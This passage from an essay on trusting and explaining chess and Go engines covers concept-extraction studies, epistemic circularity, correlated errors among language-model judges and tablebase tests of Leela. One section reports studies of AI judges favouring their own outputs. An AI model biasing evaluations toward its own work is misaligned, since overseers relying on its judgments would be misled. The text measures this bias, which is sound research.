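Press and Golubev showed pairs of positions to 15 titled chess masters. Each pair came with one explanation from BinProp and one from direct prompting, and the masters chose which better explained why one of the positions was better for White or Black. They preferred BinProp in 59.9% of 232 responses, but the 95% interval runs from 48.5% to 70.9%, so the result is compatible with no preference. On questions where all the masters agreed, the figure was 74.6%, but there were only 71 responses and the interval was wider (48.4% to 94.7%).

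The results were slightly clearer when Press and Golubev ignored the method and asked whether masters preferred the explanation with the higher score. The masters did in 60.8% of responses overall (49.8% to 71.5%) and in 68.4% on questions where at least three-quarters of them agreed (51.4% to 84.0%). The score seems to have some connection with what strong players like. But this was a test of plausibility, because the masters judged whether an explanation seemed right and were not asked to use it in new positions.

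Other work on chess commentary has tested whether it helps players and whether its claims are accurate. In *Communicating Chess Strategies in Natural Language*, Cui, Ling and Ng (2026) have a language model turn a small tree of engine moves into a written plan for answering the opponent's possible replies. As Press and Golubev describe the test, human or language-model players then follow the plan in chess puzzles, and Stockfish scores the positions they reach. This is closer to what a student needs, because a plan that reads well but doesn't help the player will score poorly. *Hallucinations on the Board*, by Hebbar and colleagues (2026), breaks commentary into single claims, checks the factual ones with chess software, and measures how much of the experts' own commentary it covers. That test can catch a mention of a bishop that isn't there, but a commentary could still pass it while listing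 true facts that have no bearing on the choice of move.

On BinProp's own measure, an adapted version of the written plans scored 2.4%, and an earlier method called Concept-Guided Chess Commentary scored 5.1%. These scores are low partly because advice about how to answer various replies is hard to turn into a feature that is present or absent on a board. The earlier method also has a more serious weakness. It explained a knight move to e4 in a 1980 game between Karpov and Ermenkov by pointing to the centralized knight, which is accurate, but knights stand in the centre in many positions where neither side is better.

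### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

All of these methods describe moves with features that people can already put into words or code. Schut and colleagues wanted to find ideas in AlphaZero that people might not have, so they started from its search instead of a list of named concepts. The search contains the line of play that AlphaZero rates highest and other lines that it rates lower. If an idea explains why one line is rated highest, some pattern in the network's activations should be stronger along that line than along the others.

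They represent a concept as a list of weights, *v*, with one weight for each activation in a layer. Let *z*ₜ⁺ be the activations after *t* half-moves of the preferred line, and *z*ₜ⁻ the activations at the same point in a worse line. The method then looks for the *v* that

minimizes ‖*v*‖₁, subject to *v* · *z*ₜ⁺ ≥ *v* · *z*ₜ⁻ for every *t* up to the end of the line.

The product *v* · *z* is a weighted sum that measures how strongly the concept is present. The quantity ‖*v*‖₁ adds up the sizes of the weights, and keeping it small sets most of them to zero, so that the concept relies on few activations. (A practical version also needs a margin between the two sides, since a *v* made up entirely of zeros satisfies the inequalities as written.)

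In an invented network with two activations, the preferred line might give (3, 5) and then (4, 2), and the worse line (1, 6) and then (2, 4). The weights (1, 0) satisfy both conditions, because 3 is more than 1 and 4 is more than 2, while the weights (0, 1) satisfy neither. Schut and colleagues add further inequalities from worse lines that branch off later, and they reverse the inequality to find ideas that AlphaZero's plan avoids. The problem is convex, so standard methods can find the best solution without stopping at an inferior one.

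A list of weights that fits one position may fit it only by chance, so Schut and colleagues tested whether each concept could be taught. They searched for other positions in which the same weights separated the preferred line from a worse one, which they called prototypes. For the student, they chose an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version's first choice in fewer than 20% of a concept's prototypes. They trained the student to match the final version's move probabilities on some of the prototypes and tested it on the rest. For comparison, they trained the same student on random positions from AlphaZero's games.

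The student learned the concept's positions faster from prototypes than from random positions. After 50 passes through a small set of prototypes, it played the test positions as well as a version of AlphaZero with 10,000 to 250,000 rounds of ordinary training. This is good evidence that the prototypes shared something the student could use in other positions.

Requiring that the student not already know the concept removed 97.6% of the candidates. Schut and colleagues then tried to reconstruct each remaining concept from patterns in AlphaZero's activations, using positions from its own games and, separately, from human games. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's games always gave the better reconstruction, which removed 27.1% of the rest. Out of 10,000 candidates, about 175 would survive both filters. The second filter shows that a concept is more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human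 ones, but some player may still know it. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that a new idea is often a combination of old ones in an unfamiliar setting.

Each of the four grandmasters first solved puzzles based on three or four concepts, then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's lines of play, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. They received no verbal explanations, and nobody told them which puzzles shared a concept.

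| Grandmaster | Matched AlphaZero before | Matched AlphaZero after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

Every player improved, although the fourth improved by only one puzzle. Results rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which would put the gain about seven standard errors above zero. That standard error is too small to be consistent with their own counts. With eight rises, two falls and a total gain of 11 puzzles, the standard error across concepts must be at least 0.3, so the gain is less than three standard errors above zero, which is still some evidence of improvement.

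The reason for the improvement is also uncertain. No comparison group of grandmasters studied random positions from AlphaZero's games, as the student network had done. The players may simply have learned to expect strange moves and look for them, which Schut and colleagues say they cannot rule out. The later puzzles may also have been easier, since each round had only four per concept. Schut and colleagues call the human study "preliminary" and its result a proof of concept.

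One of the puzzles shows what a player might have learned. The grandmaster developed a bishop to e3, a natural move. AlphaZero first put the bishop on g5, where Black can chase it away by moving a pawn to h6, and then retreated it to e3. The main difference is that the black pawn is now on h6, which weakens the shelter of Black's king and allows White to give up the queen for a knight and a bishop a few moves later. According to Schut and colleagues, White is better after the sacrifice if the pawn is on h6 but lost if it isn't. The puzzle therefore gives a contrastive explanation, since it includes a similar position where the sacrifice fails. A strong player could use the idea elsewhere by asking whether a small weakness would make an unsound sacrifice work. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of four puzzles beforehand and two of four afterwards.

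However, Schut and colleagues admit that it isn't obvious what this puzzle has in common with the others that share its list of weights. The grandmaster may have learned what AlphaZero's weights represent, or something simpler that happened to help.

### Move 37 as a test

AlphaGo's move 37 against Lee Sedol is the best-known candidate for machine knowledge that people lacked. It surprised Lee and the commentators. Schut and colleagues call it "an exceptionally strong, novel idea" and say that people still discuss it as an example of superhuman knowledge.

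AlphaGo placed the stone at P10, on the fifth line from the right edge. Players traditionally prefer the third or fourth line for such moves, because a stone on the fifth lets the opponent take territory underneath it. The obvious explanation, that AlphaGo gave up this territory for influence over the centre of the board, would also fit almost any other stone on the fifth line, including many bad ones. To be useful in other games, the explanation would have to specify when the exchange is worthwhile. It could then be tested on versions of the position with one or two stones moved, including some where the move still works and some where it fails.

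Press and Golubev made a start on such an explanation with KataGo, a later Go engine. They compared P10 with KataGo's three highest-ranked alternatives, continued the game for eight half-moves after each, and listed three BinProp motifs that held after P10 but after none of the others. This is weaker evidence than their main test because the motifs were tested on only these four continuations. A motif that was true or false at random would have a 1 in 16 chance of holding after P10 alone, so in a library of 35 motifs, the number that Opus 5 produced for Go, about two would fit by luck. The three motifs may still describe what was special about the move, but their fit is not enough to show that they do.

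Both kinds of explanation also assume that move 37 was good. If it was a slight mistake that Lee failed to punish, they would explain a strength the move didn't have, and could sound just as sensible.

### Learning to agree with the engine

The same difficulty affects the experiments. They used Stockfish to label positions as positive or negative, and used AlphaZero's moves as the correct answers for the grandmasters. A motif or a player could therefore succeed by matching the engine, even where the engine was wrong.

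The bishop pair shows how this could happen. Most of the BinProp libraries contain a motif for having two bishops when the opponent doesn't. Suppose, for illustration, that Stockfish overrated this advantage by half a pawn. More positions with the bishop pair would then be in the "better" half of the 200,000, and the motif would show a larger gap. It would also do well on nearby negatives in which the player had given up a bishop, because Stockfish's evaluation would drop too far. Nothing in the procedure would reveal the error, and a student who applied the lesson would agree with Stockfish more often and play worse.

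Press and Golubev offer evidence that better motifs reflect what they call objective move quality. They turned random sets of ten motifs into simple scoring rules and tested how often each rule agreed with Stockfish about which of two continuations was better. Sets with higher generalization scores agreed more often, with a correlation of 0.66. But Stockfish also supplied the labels for the generalization scores and the data for fitting the rules. The correlation shows that the motifs carry over from one task to another, but all of the tasks rely on Stockfish's evaluations.

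A reasonable reply to the charge of imitation is that a short description could not predict an engine's scores in new positions if those scores were full of unrelated errors. When a simple idea does predict them, the engine must be responding to something regular, and if the engine beats everyone, that regularity most likely helps it win. People and engines have also arrived at some of the same ideas separately. McGrath and colleagues could predict many human chess concepts from AlphaZero's activations. This agreement is hard to explain as copying, because AlphaZero had never seen a human game and nothing in its training rewarded human-like play.

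The reply is stronger for familiar concepts such as material than for the ideas that make an engine superhuman. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) studied a different network that plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers represented concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy. In the deeper layers, which account for its stronger play, accuracy fell to between 50% and 65%. An explanation in human terms may therefore cover the part of the evaluation that people already understood and miss the part they needed explained. BinProp's motifs are also not always compact. The instructions allow each program up to 12,000 characters, which is enough for a long list of special cases.

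An idea that is simple and predicts the engine's choices well may still describe a consistent mistake. For example, the Leela network that found winning sacrifices and then rejected them made errors that followed a pattern. "It prefers the quiet move" would predict many of its choices in new puzzles of that type, and would be a compact and faithful explanation of moves that throw away a win. Success on new positions shows that the explainer has found a pattern in the engine's evaluation, but data labelled by the same engine cannot show whether that pattern leads to good moves.

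In chess, researchers could get other data by testing whether motifs found with Stockfish's scores separate wins from draws in the small endings that computers have solved exactly. Good results there would still be weak evidence about middlegames like the one with Qc1. For those, researchers could compare the grandmasters' results against human opponents before and after the teaching, to see whether AlphaZero's ideas help people win.

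## The system's own evaluation as evidence

AlphaZero rates the retreat Qc1 as White's best move, and the line it gives in support ends in another of its own evaluations. Someone who doubts the rating could run the program again. If it still prefers Qc1, the user might reason as follows:

1. AlphaZero rates Qc1 as the best move.
2. On a second look, AlphaZero again rates Qc1 as the best move.
3. So the first rating was right.

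Both premises may be true, but the conclusion also requires that AlphaZero would probably not repeat a wrong rating. That is false if the second rating comes from the same search with the same settings. The program will then repeat a wrong rating as readily as a right one, so the second rating adds no reason to believe the first.

### Copies of the same newspaper

Ludwig Wittgenstein discusses a check of this kind in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). A man who is unsure when his train leaves recalls a page of the timetable. Wittgenstein argues that the remembered page can't confirm the remembered time unless the man can test whether he remembers the page correctly. Otherwise he is like someone who buys several copies of the morning paper to check that its report is true. Wittgenstein writes that justification "consists in appealing to something independent".

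A second copy of a newspaper could reveal a smudge or a missing line in the first, and running an engine twice could reveal that the user misread the score. But if the reporter got the story wrong, every copy contains the same mistake, and if the network's evaluation of a position is wrong, repeating the search will repeat the error.

A few paragraphs earlier, Wittgenstein describes a diarist who writes "S" whenever a certain private sensation returns. Only the diarist's own impression settles whether today's sensation is the same one, so "whatever is going to seem right to me is right", and Wittgenstein concludes that it makes no sense to talk of being right here. A chess engine's rating is more like the remembered train time, because it can be wrong. But if we count the engine's first choice as correct by definition, then, as with the diarist, no rating could be a mistake.

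### The same problem with the senses

People cannot defend the reliability of their senses without relying on them. Alston (1986), in *Epistemic Circularity*, imagines someone who tries to show that sense perception is reliable by counting how many past perceptual beliefs were true. One such belief is that there is a goldfinch outside the kitchen window. Checking it requires looking out of the window, at a photograph or at an instrument reading. The argument isn't logically circular, because its premises don't include the claim that the senses are reliable. But nobody can accept those premises without trusting the senses in practice, which Alston calls epistemic circularity. He calls a source of belief basic if every otherwise good argument for its reliability must use premises from that same source.

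Alston holds that an argument for the reliability of the senses can justify its conclusion even if its premises come from the senses. If seeing a goldfinch in the normal way, with no strong reason for doubt, is enough to justify believing that it is there, then such beliefs are justified before anyone asks whether the senses are reliable. They can therefore serve as premises in an argument that the senses are reliable. A critic might insist that the observer first needs a justified belief that seeing is reliable. Alston replies that the critic could then demand another belief, that seeing together with the first belief is reliable, and so on without end. The demands have to stop somewhere, so the critic may as well not require the first belief.

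Alston accepts that the argument can't rationally persuade anyone who really distrusts the senses. Nor can anyone show that every premise is justified, because the attempt soon leads back to the claim that the senses are reliable. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* quotes his further concession, from 1993, that a crystal-ball gazer could equally well say that if the ball is reliable, its own record will show it. Circular support therefore doesn't help us tell which sources to trust, and Alston called it "a stone instead of bread". *Selected Papers in Honor of William P. Alston* (2016) describes his overall position as "surprisingly divided".

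### A gauge that checks itself

An example Jonathan Vogel gave in 2000, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, is closer to the case of a machine. Roxanne's car has a reliable fuel gauge, but she doesn't know that it is reliable. Each day she reads the gauge and believes it. When it reads "full", she infers that the tank is full and that the gauge was therefore right. After many such days she concludes that the gauge is reliable.

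Philosophers call this procedure bootstrapping, and most agree that something is wrong with it. It is a problem for reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. The gauge is reliable, and so are Roxanne's eyesight and her reasoning from many cases to a general rule, so reliabilism implies that her conclusion is justified. Vogel takes this as a reason to reject reliabilism. *Proper bootstrapping* (2013) defends reliabilism, arguing that modest restrictions on such reasoning block the objection.

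Stewart Cohen argued in 2002 that the problem affects any theory that lets people learn things from a source before they know that the source is reliable. Such theories make knowledge of reliability too easy to get. If people must instead know first that the source is reliable, they can learn this only from some source, whose reliability they must also already know. Unless some knowledge of reliability comes without evidence, this requirement leads to the sceptical conclusion that nobody knows anything.

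Roxanne's notes are poor evidence however this dispute is settled. If the gauge had been stuck on "full", she would still have written down a perfect record for it. The subtitle of Titelbaum's *Tell Me You Love Me* includes the phrase "no-lose epistemology", which fits a test that the gauge cannot fail. Asking a man whether he is honest has a similar flaw, because an honest man and a liar would both say yes. Thomas Reid called this way of finding out ridiculous in the eighteenth century.

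The senses do better than this, even though people can check their senses only with their senses. A stick that looks bent in water feels straight, and a shape that looks like a man at dusk may turn out to be a bush up close. These checks rely on perception, but they can still show that a particular perception was wrong.

### Why engines need other support

People can't do without their senses, but they can judge an engine by its wins and losses, which don't depend on its own ratings. An engine is therefore not a basic source by Alston's definition, and its users can't argue that circular support is the only kind available.

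Alston's defence also applies only when there is no strong reason for doubt. Leela's 68% rating before the blunder Re8 gives users a reason to doubt its scores, at least in sharp positions searched at a similar setting. Another rating from Leela at that setting cannot remove the doubt, because it comes from the same process that produced the doubtful score.

Engines need not be a basic source, even in positions like the one with Qc1. Match results provide little evidence about a single move, and every human judge is weaker than AlphaZero, but a weaker judge can still provide evidence if it makes different mistakes. A second evaluation by AlphaZero can also provide evidence if it uses new information.

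### What a deeper search adds

A deeper search can overturn the first rating, as happened with the retreat in the invented chess example and with Leela's Re8. If a deeper search could have revealed such a mistake but agrees with the first rating, that agreement is some evidence that the rating is right.

As a search goes deeper, more of its branches end in checkmate or a draw, where the rules fix the value, and fewer end in network estimates. If the search has followed every defence to the end and found that White can always force checkmate, its verdict no longer depends on the network's estimates.

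In AlphaZero's kind of search, which averages its results, the network's errors shrink more gradually. Suppose that the network overrates White by 10 percentage points in every position of a certain type. If 5% of the search's runs reach the end of a game and the rest stop at positions of this type, the average will be about 9.5 points too high. If a longer search brings the share of finished games to 60%, the error falls to about 4 points. (The example ignores the fact that the search would also change which moves it explores.)

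A deeper search that still reaches few finished games may just repeat the same error. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) note in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* that advanced chess engines still struggle with some positions that experts find fairly easy. One example is a fortress, where one side has extra pieces but no way to break through, so the game should be a draw. A person can see this at once, but an engine that overvalues the extra pieces may report a large advantage after searching 20 half-moves, and again after 40, because the pieces are still there. The rules allow a player to claim a draw after 50 moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move, but that is 100 half-moves away, too far ahead for either search to reach.

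AlphaZero's line for Qc1 also stops in the middle of a game. If a much deeper search still ranked Qc1 first, a tactical oversight would be less likely, but the network could still overrate the kind of position the retreat leads to.

Outside games, more computation may not bring the system any closer to a fixed result. A language model that reconsiders an election forecast can correct its arithmetic or include a relevant poll it had left out, but it can't calculate the actual vote count in advance. Its second forecast may be better than the first, but agreement between the two is weaker evidence than agreement between a shallow chess search and one that reaches checkmate.

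### When two judges agree

A different system can also evaluate the decision. How much this adds depends on how often the two systems make the same mistakes.

Suppose two judges answer yes-or-no questions and each is right 90% of the time. If their errors are independent, both are right on 81% of questions and both are wrong on 1%. They therefore agree on 82% of questions, and when they agree, they are right 98.8% of the time (0.81 / 0.82).

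Now suppose that the second judge copies the first in 80% of cases and works independently in the rest. Out of 1,000 questions, the second judge copies 800 answers, of which 720 are right and 80 are wrong. On the other 200, both judges are right 162 times and both are wrong twice.

| Out of 1,000 questions | Independent judges | Second judge copies 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 810 | 882 |
| Both wrong | 10 | 82 |
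| Disagree | 180 | 36 |
| Share of agreed answers that are right | 98.8% | 91.5% |

The second judge is still right 90% of the time, so its results alone would not reveal the copying. The judges also agree more often than before, but an answer they agree on is now only 1.5 percentage points more likely to be right than an answer from a single judge.

Judges can share errors without copying, for example because they learned from the same books. Researchers measure this with a correlation, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the judges always err together. In the copying example it is 0.8. If two judges are each right with probability *p* and their errors have correlation *ρ*, they are both right with probability *p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*) and both wrong with probability (1 − *p*)² + *ρp*(1 − *p*). Correlation adds the same amount to both probabilities, but it has a much larger relative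 effect on the second, which would otherwise be tiny when the judges are usually right.

### How often models share their mistakes

Language models now judge one another's answers in many tests and training methods, so several groups have measured how correlated their errors are. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had models choose the better of two responses and compared their choices with reference labels. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three different companies, were 91–93% accurate on 400 pairs. But the average correlation between their errors was 0.56, and they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. If two judges are each 92% accurate and their errors have a correlation of 0.56, an answer they agree on is right about 95% of the time, compared with more than 99% if their errors were independent.

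Some of this correlation could come from wrong labels. Suppose two judges are right 96% of the time and err independently, but 4% of the labels are wrong. Both judges will usually be marked wrong on the mislabelled pairs, so each will appear about 92% accurate and their errors will show a correlation of about 0.46. Hossain and colleagues flipped up to 10% of the labels at random, which raised the correlation only from 0.208 to 0.226. But they report this test for ten weaker judges, which were already wrong on more than a third of the pairs, so a few bad labels made little difference. The test doesn't rule out that wrong labels explain part of the correlation among the strongest judges.

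A common way to express the effect of shared errors is to count effective votes, the number of independent judges whose average would be equally stable. For *n* judges with average error correlation *ρ*, this number is *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*). It approaches 1/*ρ* as more judges join, so with a correlation of 0.4 a panel of any size has fewer than 2.5 effective votes. The number doesn't predict how accurate a majority vote will be.

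*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that all nine judges were wrong on 51 items, about 5% of the total. Independent errors would have produced less than one. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used a panel to check labels for online shopping, measured a correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) estimated that its panel had about two effective votes on three tests of whether one sentence follows from another.

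| Panel | Judges | Average error correlation | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues, weaker models | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues, GPT, Claude and Grok | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |

A panel with few effective votes may still be useful. The panel in *SynthAVE* did better than any of its members. But in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the majority vote often failed to select the correct answer. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Two models picking at random among three wrong options would agree only a third of the time.

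Forecasts appear to have the same problem. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.77 between GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 typical of human forecasters. Some correlation is unavoidable, because two forecasters who both sensibly give an event a 70% chance will be off by the same amount if it doesn't happen, although neither made a mistake. The gap between models and people is therefore more informative than the 0.77 itself, provided the human figures come from comparable questions.

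Using models from different companies reduces shared errors less than one might hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that a Google model and a model from the company Writer, which have no publicly known connection, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong. It also found that more accurate models tend to share more of their errors. In Hossain and colleagues' study, strong models from different companies were about as correlated as strong models from the same company (0.42 and 0.40), while the correlation between a strong model and a weaker one was 0.07.

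A weaker judge can provide evidence that a second strong judge doesn't. Adding five weaker judges to a panel of six strong ones doubled the panel's effective number of independent votes, from 1.9 to 3.8, and raised the accuracy of its majority vote from 90.0% to 91.5%. But GPT, Claude and Grok did better by themselves, at 93.3%, because independence doesn't make up for a judge's frequent errors.

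### Models judging their own answers

A model that judges its own answer may have all the blind spots it had when it produced the answer, and it may also favour the answer because it is its own. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) defines self-preference as a judge's tendency to favour its own outputs over those of other models. The size and even the direction of the effect vary. In *UDA* (2025), models compared answers to questions from the Arena Hard test and rated their own answers anywhere from 38% lower to 90% higher than other judges did.

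Researchers have suggested several causes. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) lists a model's ability to recognise its own writing, and examines two others, the style of the responses and the data used in later training. None of these three depends on whether an answer is right.

But a model may rate its own text higher because the text really is better, as *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) points out, so a preference for its own answers isn't always a bias. Where correct answers are available, researchers can test for bias by looking only at cases where the model's own answer is worse. Without correct answers, they have to compare the model's ratings with those of other models, as *UDA* did. If one model were the first to get some kind of question right while the others still shared the old mistake, this comparison would make its correct judgments look like self-preference.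 The strongest system would therefore be the hardest to test this way, and people also have the fewest other judges for it.

### A theorem about accuracy and trust

A mathematical result also limits what a system can certify. Panigrahy and Sharan prove that, under strict definitions of the three terms, no AI system can be accurate, trusted and human-level all at once.

In one formal model, a system either answers a question or abstains. It is accurate if it never gives a false answer, however often it abstains. A group of people trust it if they all assume that it is accurate. It has human-level reasoning if it has some chance of solving every problem for which a person has a provably correct solution.

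The proof constructs such a problem. The system, called A, must decide whether computer programs always stop or may run forever. In the simplest version, A always finishes and gives the same answer each time. Panigrahy and Sharan write a program that runs A on the program's own text. The program loops forever if A answers that it stops, and stops at once if A gives any other answer.

If A answers "it stops", the program runs forever and A is wrong. If A answers "it doesn't stop", the program stops and A is also wrong. So if A is accurate, it has to abstain, and the program then stops. Anyone who assumes that A is accurate can therefore prove that the program stops, but A can never give that answer.

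In this simple version, people don't need to trust A, because they can run the program and watch it stop. The full proof also covers systems that use randomness or might never finish. It uses a new program that can take infinitely many inputs, each consisting of another program and a supposed record of A examining it. If the record is genuine and shows that A certified the other program, the new program runs that program and returns a different output. Otherwise it returns zero. If A is accurate, every program it certifies will stop, so the new program always stops too. But an accurate A could never certify the new program, because someone could then give the new program its own text and the record of that certification, and its output would have to differ from itself. Nobody can test all the inputs, so people's proof that the new program always stops depends on assuming that A is accurate.

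Retraining A to handle this program doesn't help for long, because the same construction produces a new one for the retrained system. Allowing some errors doesn't remove the problem. Panigrahy and Sharan also consider systems that always finish and, when they don't abstain, give probabilities within 25 percentage points of the true ones. For any such system, there is a program that provably stops with a probability of at least 99%, but on which the system always abstains. They also prove a finite version, in which an accurate system must abstain on whether a certain program stops within a time limit unless the system itself runs for nearly that long.

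Very little of this carries over to ordinary decisions. The difficult programs all contain the system and respond to its verdict, and Panigrahy and Sharan say that a system that fails on them could still solve a vast number of other problems. People have the same weakness. Someone who must answer yes or no to "Will you answer no to this question?" cannot answer truthfully, although a bystander can. Panigrahy and Sharan do not claim that human reasoning is superior in general. A medical system that was right about every patient would still fail their test of human-level reasoning because of one contrived program. The theorem also gives no reason to doubt AlphaZero's rating of Qc1, because the true value of a chess position doesn't change with AlphaZero's answer.

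## Relying on a system because it is usually right

Most people who follow a chess engine's advice do so because its results show that it plays better than they do. Written out, their reasoning has four steps:

1. The system is more reliable than the user in this domain.
2. The present case belongs to the domain.
3. The user's own reasons add nothing to the system's verdict.
4. So the user should accept the verdict.

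People reason in much the same way about doctors and weather forecasters. The conclusion is only that accepting the verdict is the user's best option, not that the verdict is right. But all three premises have to hold. A program that beats everyone at chess could still misjudge a kind of position that any club player understands, and a user who knows something special about a case might do better than a system that is stronger on average.

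### Reliability without transparency

Users depend most heavily on this reasoning when nobody can follow how the system works. In 2009, the philosopher Paul Humphreys defined a process as epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person doesn't know all of its "epistemically relevant elements", meaning the parts that bear on whether its result is right. Study can remove this opacity unless the process is essentially opaque, meaning that human limits prevent the person from ever knowing all of these elements.

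In *Grounds for Trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) treat the relevant elements of a process as the steps of a justification, so a process is opaque to people who can't reach and check every step. Someone who knows how a processor's circuits work could justify each step of a program that only prints "hello world", but nobody could do this for a game engine. At one multiplication a second, a person would need more than three years to use each of the 109 million numbers in the Leela network once, and a search may evaluate thousands of positions.

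Durán and Formanek argue that researchers are justified in believing a result if it comes from a reliable computation, one that gives trustworthy results most of the time. This view, called computational reliabilism, doesn't require people to check every step. If it did, they could never be justified in believing a strong AI system's output. Durán and Formanek adapt the reliabilism of the philosopher Alvin Goldman, who used an espresso machine as an example. A single good cup may be luck, but if a reliable machine made it, tomorrow's cup will probably be good too.

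Goldman's version doesn't require anyone to show that the process is reliable. Durán and Formanek want researchers to give reasons for thinking that it is, and for thinking that their tests of reliability are sound. This rules out the kind of bootstrapping Roxanne did with her fuel gauge. Durán and Formanek admit they can't say where the chain of reasons ends.

Durán and Formanek describe four sources of support. Verification and validation, which they count as one source, check that a program correctly solves its equations and that the results match measurements. In robustness analysis, researchers look for results that very different models share. In their example, one simulation of a flu epidemic in Italy represented individual people and another used larger groups. The two agreed closely on when the epidemic would peak, although the model with groups had 5–10% more of the population infected.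 The other two sources are the past successes and failures of the techniques researchers use, and expert knowledge, which Durán and Formanek consider rather weak by itself.

*Beyond Transparency* (Durán, 2026) extends the view from simulations to algorithms in general, including machine learning. The deciding factor is how people specified, coded, used and maintained the algorithm. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) summarises an earlier version of the view using three groups of indicators: technical robustness, links to established scientific practice, and the social processes by which communities accept an algorithm.

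Some of these indicators have little to do with truth. For example, a community may accept a program because it is convenient. Verification is also less useful for a neural network than for a simulation, because no equations specify what the trained network should compute. Much of the support for relying on a network therefore has to come from comparing its outputs with known answers. Where there are no known answers, researchers can only measure the network's reliability on other cases and judge how far the result applies to the new ones.

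### Testing Leela on solved endgames

Chess tablebases store solutions for positions with very few pieces, currently up to seven including the kings. *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (2016) used them to study human players' mistakes.

In *On the Road to Perfection?*, Haque, Wei and Müller (2022) used tablebases to check Leela's moves in nine kinds of endings with three or four pieces. They included every distinct legal position in which a wrong move could turn a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss, about 20.7 million positions. Only such moves counted as mistakes, so a slow win was as good as a fast one. They tested a weak network from early in training and the strongest one as of May 2021, each with and without a search of 400 runs. Their counts add up as follows.

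| Network | Mistakes without search | Mistakes with search |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 2,062,448 (10%) | 171,949 (0.8%) |
| Strong | 47,586 (0.23%) | 714 (0.003%) |

With search, the strong network made one mistake in about 29,000 positions. This is very good evidence that it is reliable in these endings when it uses search, and the result doesn't depend on any engine's evaluation.

The mistakes were unevenly spread, however. With search, the strong network made none in 2.4 million positions with a rook on each side, but 423 in 4.7 million positions with a pawn on each side. Without search, the network did worse on rarer kinds of position. In endings with a queen against a rook, only 3.4% of positions were draws, and the network made mistakes in about 2% of those, compared with 0.25% of all positions in that ending. Haque and colleagues also grouped positions by how many moves ahead checkmate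 lay, and the network made more mistakes in groups that contained fewer positions.

Search corrected every mistake when checkmate was close, but some remained in positions where it was further away. In one of those positions, two king moves win and a third only draws. Leela chose the drawing move and switched to a winning one only after about 12,000 runs of the search.

These results are hard to apply to a middlegame. With four pieces left, a search can often reach the end of the game, but a search from the position where AlphaZero plays Qc1 has to stop long before that. Even a small change in material can matter. *Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?* (Sadmine, Husna and Müller, 2023) compares the networks of two engines, without search, on endings with three, four and five pieces. It scores won and drawn positions separately, which gives 32 comparisons.

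| Pieces | Stockfish made fewer mistakes | Leela made fewer mistakes | Equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| 4 | 3 | 11 | 0 |
| 5 | 9 | 3 | 0 |

Someone who had tested the engines only on four-piece endings would have picked Leela, which was usually the wrong choice for the five-piece endings. In the five-piece endings, Black always had a single pawn against two stronger white pieces, so the type of position changed along with the number of pieces. But a middlegame differs from a four-piece ending much more than those five-piece endings do. Search also narrowed the gap between the engines in the four sets of positions where Sadmine and colleagues tried it.

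Some of the findings should carry over to middlegames better than the error rates do. In Haque and colleagues' tests, both training and search greatly reduced mistakes in nearly every ending, and the best explanation is that both generally make Leela better at chess. Together with Leela's wins in whole games, this supports the claim that it is more reliable than its users in middlegames, though not that it makes only one mistake in 29,000 moves there.

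### Checking AlphaFold's confidence

Biologists can sometimes find the right answer after a system has given its own. AlphaFold, another DeepMind program, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. It also gives a confidence score from 0 to 100 for the predicted position of each amino acid. According to *Fold or flop* (2026), part of the network learned to produce these scores by estimating how closely distances between atoms in a prediction would match those in the experimental structure. The scores are therefore the system's evaluation of its own predictions, but people can compare them with experiments.

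*AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses* (Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues, 2023) makes this comparison for proteins whose structures had recently been determined. It lays each prediction over the structure that other researchers had worked out from X-ray experiments and measures the distances between matching atoms. The distances below are in ångströms (Å), or ten-billionths of a metre. Two bonded carbon atoms are about 1.5 Å apart.

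| AlphaFold's confidence | Median error | Errors above 2 Å |
|---|---|---|
| Above 90 | 0.6 Å | 10% |
| 80 to 90 | 1.1 Å | 22% |
| 70 to 80 | 1.5 Å | 33% |
| Below 70 | 3.5 Å | 77% |

The errors grow steadily as confidence falls, so the score is useful. But one in ten positions with scores above 90, usually labelled "very high confidence", is off by more than 2 Å. By comparison, when researchers crystallise the same protein in two different ways, matching atoms differ by a median of only 0.3 Å.

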